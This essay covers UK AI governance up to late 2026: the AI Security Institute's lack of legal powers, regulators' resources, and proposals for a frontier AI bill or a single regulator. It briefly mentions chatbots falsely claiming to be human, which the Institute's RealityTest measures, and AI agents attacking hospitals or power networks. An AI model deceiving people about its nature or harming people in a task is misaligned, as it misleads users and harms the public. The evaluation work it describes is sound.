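Ministers presented the arrangement as a division of labour. In a statement published by UK Parliament on 19 September 2023, the day after the CMA released its foundation models report, the government described the Taskforce as a source of insight into frontier AI. It praised the CMA and the MHRA separately for acting on their own initiative. In November, Mian told MPs that regulators could deal with most uses of AI, and that the gap had been "on the safety side", which was why the government had invested in the Institute.

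Clifford thought that for most uses of AI, regulators needed more capacity and skills rather than new powers. The medicines regulator, for example, can already require a medicine to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. He made an exception for general-purpose AI, where he said the Institute could make a unique contribution. But the Institute could contribute only capacity, not powers, and regulators' powers were weakest over general-purpose models.

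The Ada Lovelace Institute described the result as "all eyes, no hands". The AI Safety Institute could study a frontier model closely but could not make the developer change it, and its findings might never reach the regulators, who could sometimes make a company change its product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) called for a new look at the AI Safety Institute's role within a wider system of AI governance.

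Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute also questioned how much testing could achieve. They reviewed published research and interviewed people from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They found that evaluations were useful but could not establish on their own whether products built on a foundation model were safe, as reported in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. For example, a bank could build an assistant by adding its own data and instructions to a model that had passed every test, and the assistant might still give customers bad advice.

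If the Institute had given regulators all its test results, developers that shared models voluntarily might have stopped doing so for fear of being fined, and some of the results would have been too dangerous to circulate widely. The government could have reduced both problems by agreeing in advance which kinds of findings would go to which regulators, but developers would have kept some influence over those terms as long as access was voluntary.

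The government was right to pool its experts, and the Taskforce's quick recruitment supports that decision. The criticism is also right, because the government could have pooled them and still given their findings a route to enforcement. A central team could have tested models for the regulators and explained the results, while the regulators decided how to act within their own powers.

### The Institute in 2026

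Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes its staff as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. On its website, the Institute calls itself a research organisation within DSIT and says it tests leading systems before their public release. DSIT was abolished in July 2026, and the Institute has probably moved to the centre of government with the rest of AI policy.

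The change of name and department did not give the Institute legal powers. In 2026 it still needed developers' agreement to access unreleased models and could not block a release, despite proposals to put it on a statutory footing.

The AI Security Institute's international links are easier to trace than its links with UK regulators. It announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. A published arrangement for sending its test results to the ICO, the CMA or other UK regulators is hard to find. Officials may share findings privately, as they would have to with sensitive ones, but outsiders cannot tell how often they do or whether regulators act on them.

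Regulators can use some of the Institute's work without any special arrangement. In June 2026 the Institute publicly released parts of its evaluation software, adding to Inspect, its existing set of testing tools. A regulator would need a few capable engineers to get much benefit from these tools, but could then test a chatbot in its own sector without building everything itself.

That month the Institute also published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. It based the test on how real users try to find out, and covered text and speech in five languages. This matters to several regulators because a chatbot that claims to be human could mislead a shopper or make a scam more convincing. If the Institute found that a model often claimed to be human, it could publish the result and ask the developer to fix it. The CMA could go further and fine a shop that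 used the model to mislead customers.

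## The dispute over new AI legislation

By 2023 it was widely accepted that regulators needed more money and technical staff for AI. Ministers expected better-equipped regulators to manage with existing law for the time being, but several parliamentary committees and research organisations thought new law would be necessary. Their main proposals were a duty on regulators to have regard to the white paper's five principles, binding requirements on frontier developers, and a single AI regulator.

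### Waiting and its costs

Michelle Donelan and senior officials told MPs that AI did not yet need its own legislation and that making the technology safer and building up regulators mattered more, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

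The European Union's experience gave this argument some support. In the Internet Policy Review article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) noted that large language models had forced EU lawmakers to revise their draft AI Act before they had passed it. Changing an Act of Parliament usually takes another Act, while a regulator can rewrite its guidance in a few months.

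In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. In *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee warned that the white paper's approach was already in danger of falling behind the technology. It argued that if the UK delayed legislating, rules written elsewhere might become the default even if they were less effective.

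That last argument is about influence more than protection. Developers selling across Europe would have to follow the EU's rules whether or not the UK passed its own, so British users might get some of the benefit. But no UK regulator could use EU law to fine a developer or demand its test results.

The committee's timing was sound because a general election had to take place by January 2025, and a bill left out of the next session would probably have to wait for a new Parliament. The King's Speech on 7 November 2023, five days after the Bletchley summit, included a bill on self-driving vehicles but none on AI generally.

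In February 2024 the government set out when it might change its mind. As Computer Weekly reported, it would consider binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures could prove "incommensurate to the risk". In its response to the white paper consultation, it said it would legislate only if:

- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures
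- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- new rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These conditions are reasonable, but nobody outside government could tell when ministers would consider them met. In May 2024 the Commons committee asked for measurable criteria, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and for quarterly reports to Parliament on whether developments had met them. With the election approaching, the committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers, and no longer asked for an immediate bill.

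The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought extensive legislation aimed only at language models was premature and might stifle innovation, but it also wanted standardised powers for regulators and compulsory tests for the most dangerous models. At least some of these measures would have required Parliament to legislate, although the committee is sometimes counted as a supporter of waiting.

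The Lords' position is consistent because some laws become outdated faster than others. A rule on how developers must filter a chatbot's training data might be useless within two years, but a power to demand any safety tests that a developer has carried out would apply to chatbots, agents and systems that nobody has designed yet. Sunak's objection is strong against detailed technical rules but much weaker against powers to find out what a company is doing.

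### How far money and coordination could go

techUK, the technology trade association, supported regulation through existing bodies, provided that the government equipped them for it. Companies already knew these regulators, and a bank would not have to satisfy both the FCA and a new AI authority over the same product.

Roberts and colleagues made a fuller case for the sector-led approach. Like DSIT, they argued that the right level of scrutiny depends on how an AI system is used. They added that sector regulators can act without waiting for Parliament. For example, the College of Policing issued guidance, based on existing data protection and human rights law, on how police forces in England and Wales should use live facial recognition.

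But the protection guidance gives depends on the strength of the legislation behind it, as the article also pointed out. It predicted that ministers' enthusiasm for innovation would weaken the checks on AI, and saw the greatest risk in general-purpose systems that affect many sectors at once. It also said the UK's success would depend heavily on decisions made elsewhere, especially in the EU. It called for stronger powers, more capacity and better coordination for the sector regulators, not for the UK to abandon its approach.

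In an article published in May 2023, less than two months after the white paper, Roberts and colleagues said the planned central functions sounded promising but noted that the government had said little about their resources or structure. Their caution proved justified, since the regulators still had no steering committee a year later.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that more funding could not close every gap, because in some parts of the economy no regulator was responsible for applying the principles. A larger budget would let the EHRC investigate more employers who use AI to choose staff, but would not make any regulator monitor recruitment routinely. The institute therefore wanted statutory duties as well as powers. The government could reply that equality and data protection law already covered those employers, but the institute's legal study had found that such laws often failed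 to protect people in practice.

Regulators gave the best evidence for putting funding first. On 4 February 2026, representatives of Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* summarised their message in its headline and reported that statutory powers alone could not deal with the harms. The ICO also told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

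Regulators know best what limits their daily work, so this evidence deserves considerable weight. But they also have an interest in larger budgets, and perhaps in avoiding a new regulator that might take over some of their responsibilities. More importantly, the inquiry was about human rights, where the three regulators already have substantial powers over the organisations that use AI. Their evidence is a good reason to fund the EHRC before rewriting equality law, but funding alone would not let anyone inspect a frontier model before release, because no regulator had the power to do so.

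### A duty to have regard to the principles

The "due regard" duty that the white paper proposed was the mildest of the three options.

Public bodies already have a similar duty on equality, under the Equality Act 2010. Courts have held that a body must consider equality seriously and with an open mind before it makes a decision, and cannot simply add a paragraph about it afterwards. It may then decide that other considerations are more important. If it fails to consider equality at all, someone affected can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. The court can cancel the decision, but it usually sends the matter back for the body to decide again.

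If Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to decide whether exam boards could mark essays with a language model, the new duty would require it to consider whether students could find out how the model had marked their essays and challenge the result. A student could take Ofqual to court for ignoring these questions, but not just for giving them less weight than the student wanted.

A statutory duty to consider the principles would have helped the regulators who told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for doing so. It would also have made it harder for a busy regulator to put off work on AI indefinitely. But it would not have paid for staff, and a regulator with a flat budget might have had to take people off investigations to document how it had considered the principles. It would also have placed no obligation on developers and done nothing for sectors without a regulator.

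Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament. This would suit a regulator that wants flexibility. However, a regulator that has considered both safety and growth can lawfully reach almost any reasonable decision, so a duty to weigh them would do little to change the behaviour of one that did not want to act.

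The government never introduced the duty. In February 2024 it kept the principles voluntary while it waited for the regulators' strategic updates, and the election came before it had decided.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, another Conservative peer, tried to legislate without the government through a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by an individual member. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament closed for the election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Its second clause would write the white paper's principles into law, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, and Holmes's had not by late 2026.

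### Binding requirements on frontier developers

A law on frontier developers would have to specify which models it covered, what their developers must do, who would check that they did it, and what would happen if a developer refused.

Frontier AI is difficult to define in law because the most convenient measure, the computing power used in training, is not the most relevant. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, but it does not show whether the finished model can help with a cyberattack. Better methods may also later produce the same abilities with less computing power. Tests of a model's abilities are more relevant, but they require a finished model. A UK law could use computing power to decide which developers must test their models,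 and the test results to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

This option would most directly address regulators' lack of powers over developers. It would also ease the shortage of expertise somewhat, because companies would have to produce evidence that officials otherwise have to gather themselves. But the FCA would still need people who could examine a bank's AI assistant, and the EHRC would still lack data scientists. Parliament would also have to choose an enforcer, since the AI Security Institute was not a regulator.

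Opponents of binding rules could point to promises developers had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but told reporters that governments would have to add regulatory measures. His main concern proved justified in 2026, when MPs heard that companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

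Developers might also respond to binding rules by releasing models later in the UK or showing the Institute only what the law required. Parliament could make minimal disclosure less likely by letting the Institute keep its voluntary agreements in addition to the access the law guaranteed. Delayed releases are harder to avoid, because the UK is a much smaller market than the United States.

Some developers might be entirely beyond UK regulators' reach. Most of the companies behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, as MPs acknowledged in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee was especially concerned about Chinese models with published weights. A British business can download one without becoming the developer's customer, which leaves a UK regulator with very little leverage over the developer.

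### Labour's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim of placing requirements on these companies, but the government did not list an AI bill among its planned laws. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would follow in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

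The government's proposed AI bill did not appear in 2025. One witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose inquiry opened that July, that even the consultation on the bill was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

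A narrow bill would have been defensible as a first step, since it could have covered severe dangers without reopening every question about AI at work or in public services. But it would not have addressed the witness's criticism, because most people encounter AI through products built on models that companies have already released. A bill limited to future models would have left those products to regulators with the same staff and powers as before.

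Kyle's plan for the Institute could also have meant that Parliament would give it permanent legal status and a more secure budget, a right to examine models, or a power to block their release. Only the power to block releases would have made it a regulator. With only a right to examine models, its researchers could have found a dangerous fault in any covered model but would still have relied on the developer to fix it.

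The Institute's expertise grew while the legislation stalled. By October 2026, it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). That was roughly three times as many as in May 2024.

### A single AI regulator

Proposals for a new AI body vary widely in what the body would do. In *AI Regulation Report 2*, Holmes (2025) explained that he wanted an AI Authority to monitor how well the overall system worked and whether regulators were applying the principles. His authority would mainly have coordinated existing regulators.

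On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee of MPs and peers described the law as "patchy and confused" and complained that developers had too much freedom to pass liability to less powerful companies that used their models. Under its proposals, companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal manipulation.

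The committee also wanted an independent statutory oversight body. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes the body as a central place to raise concerns, responsible for monitoring harms and overseeing AI companies. Two months later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a regulator concerned mainly with safety.

| Proposed body | Main job | Power over developers |
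|---|---|---|
| AI Authority (Holmes) | Monitor the regulatory system and how regulators apply the principles | Mostly indirect, through existing regulators |
| Oversight body (Joint Committee on Human Rights) | Protect people's rights across all sectors | Codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions |
| Safety regulator (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) | Control the risks of the most dangerous systems | Could require outside checks, pause training, prevent release and suspend services |

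The business committee wanted its regulator to be separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The separation would let the Institute's researchers keep working closely with developers without deciding whether to punish them. But the regulator would have to either recruit from the same small group of experts or depend on the Institute to interpret every test.

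A single regulator could take responsibility for risks that belong to no sector. Giving existing regulators larger budgets or a duty to consider the principles would not achieve this. A single regulator could also pool scarce specialists, as the Alan Turing Institute's proposed hub would have done. But it would know less than the MHRA about medical devices and less than the FCA about banks, so those regulators would still need their own technical staff. It would also need a substantial new budget, and Parliament would not necessarily make it a strong regulator.

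DSIT originally objected that a new cross-sector regulator would cause confusion and conflict with existing ones. This is persuasive if the new body would make its own decisions about AI in banks and hospitals. It is weaker against the business committee's proposal. No existing regulator controls the training or release of frontier models, so the new one would have little to conflict with.

Devolution would complicate a comprehensive law more than a narrow one, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control much of their own health and education policy. Roberts and colleagues explained that a cross-sector AI law would have to be based on subjects reserved to Westminster, such as data protection, or get the consent of the devolved administrations. Otherwise it would break the convention that Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without consent.

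A new regulator would also take years to set up. Ministers published their draft online safety bill in May 2021, and companies' first duties to protect users took effect in March 2025, nearly four years later, even though Ofcom already existed and could start preparing early. On the same timetable, an AI regulator would not begin enforcing its rules until mid-2030, even if ministers had published a draft bill on the day of the human rights committee's report. The delay gives supporters of a new regulator a reason to start immediately, but it is also a reason to fund existing regulators in the meantime, whatever Parliament eventually decides.

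### The government's answer in autumn 2026

On 4 September 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still sufficient. Later that month Narayan (2026) neither promised nor ruled out a bill, telling Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

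In his October statement, Narayan accepted that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Better defences might limit the damage if an agent attacked a hospital or a power network, but they would not give officials any say over how its developer had tested it.

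The government replied to the human rights committee after the two-month deadline. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the Institute, and said it would keep the existing framework under review. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported that Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had already criticised ministers for waiting to see what happened in such a fast-moving industry.

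At the end of November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a mainly international response, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that he wanted countries to agree during the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they managed risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked companies to be transparent, offering them the Institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

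An international agreement could do more about models that companies build and release abroad than a UK law could. Each country would still need someone to enforce it, and no UK regulator had the power to do so. The business committee had anticipated this problem less than two weeks earlier, when it supported an international convention but warned that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.
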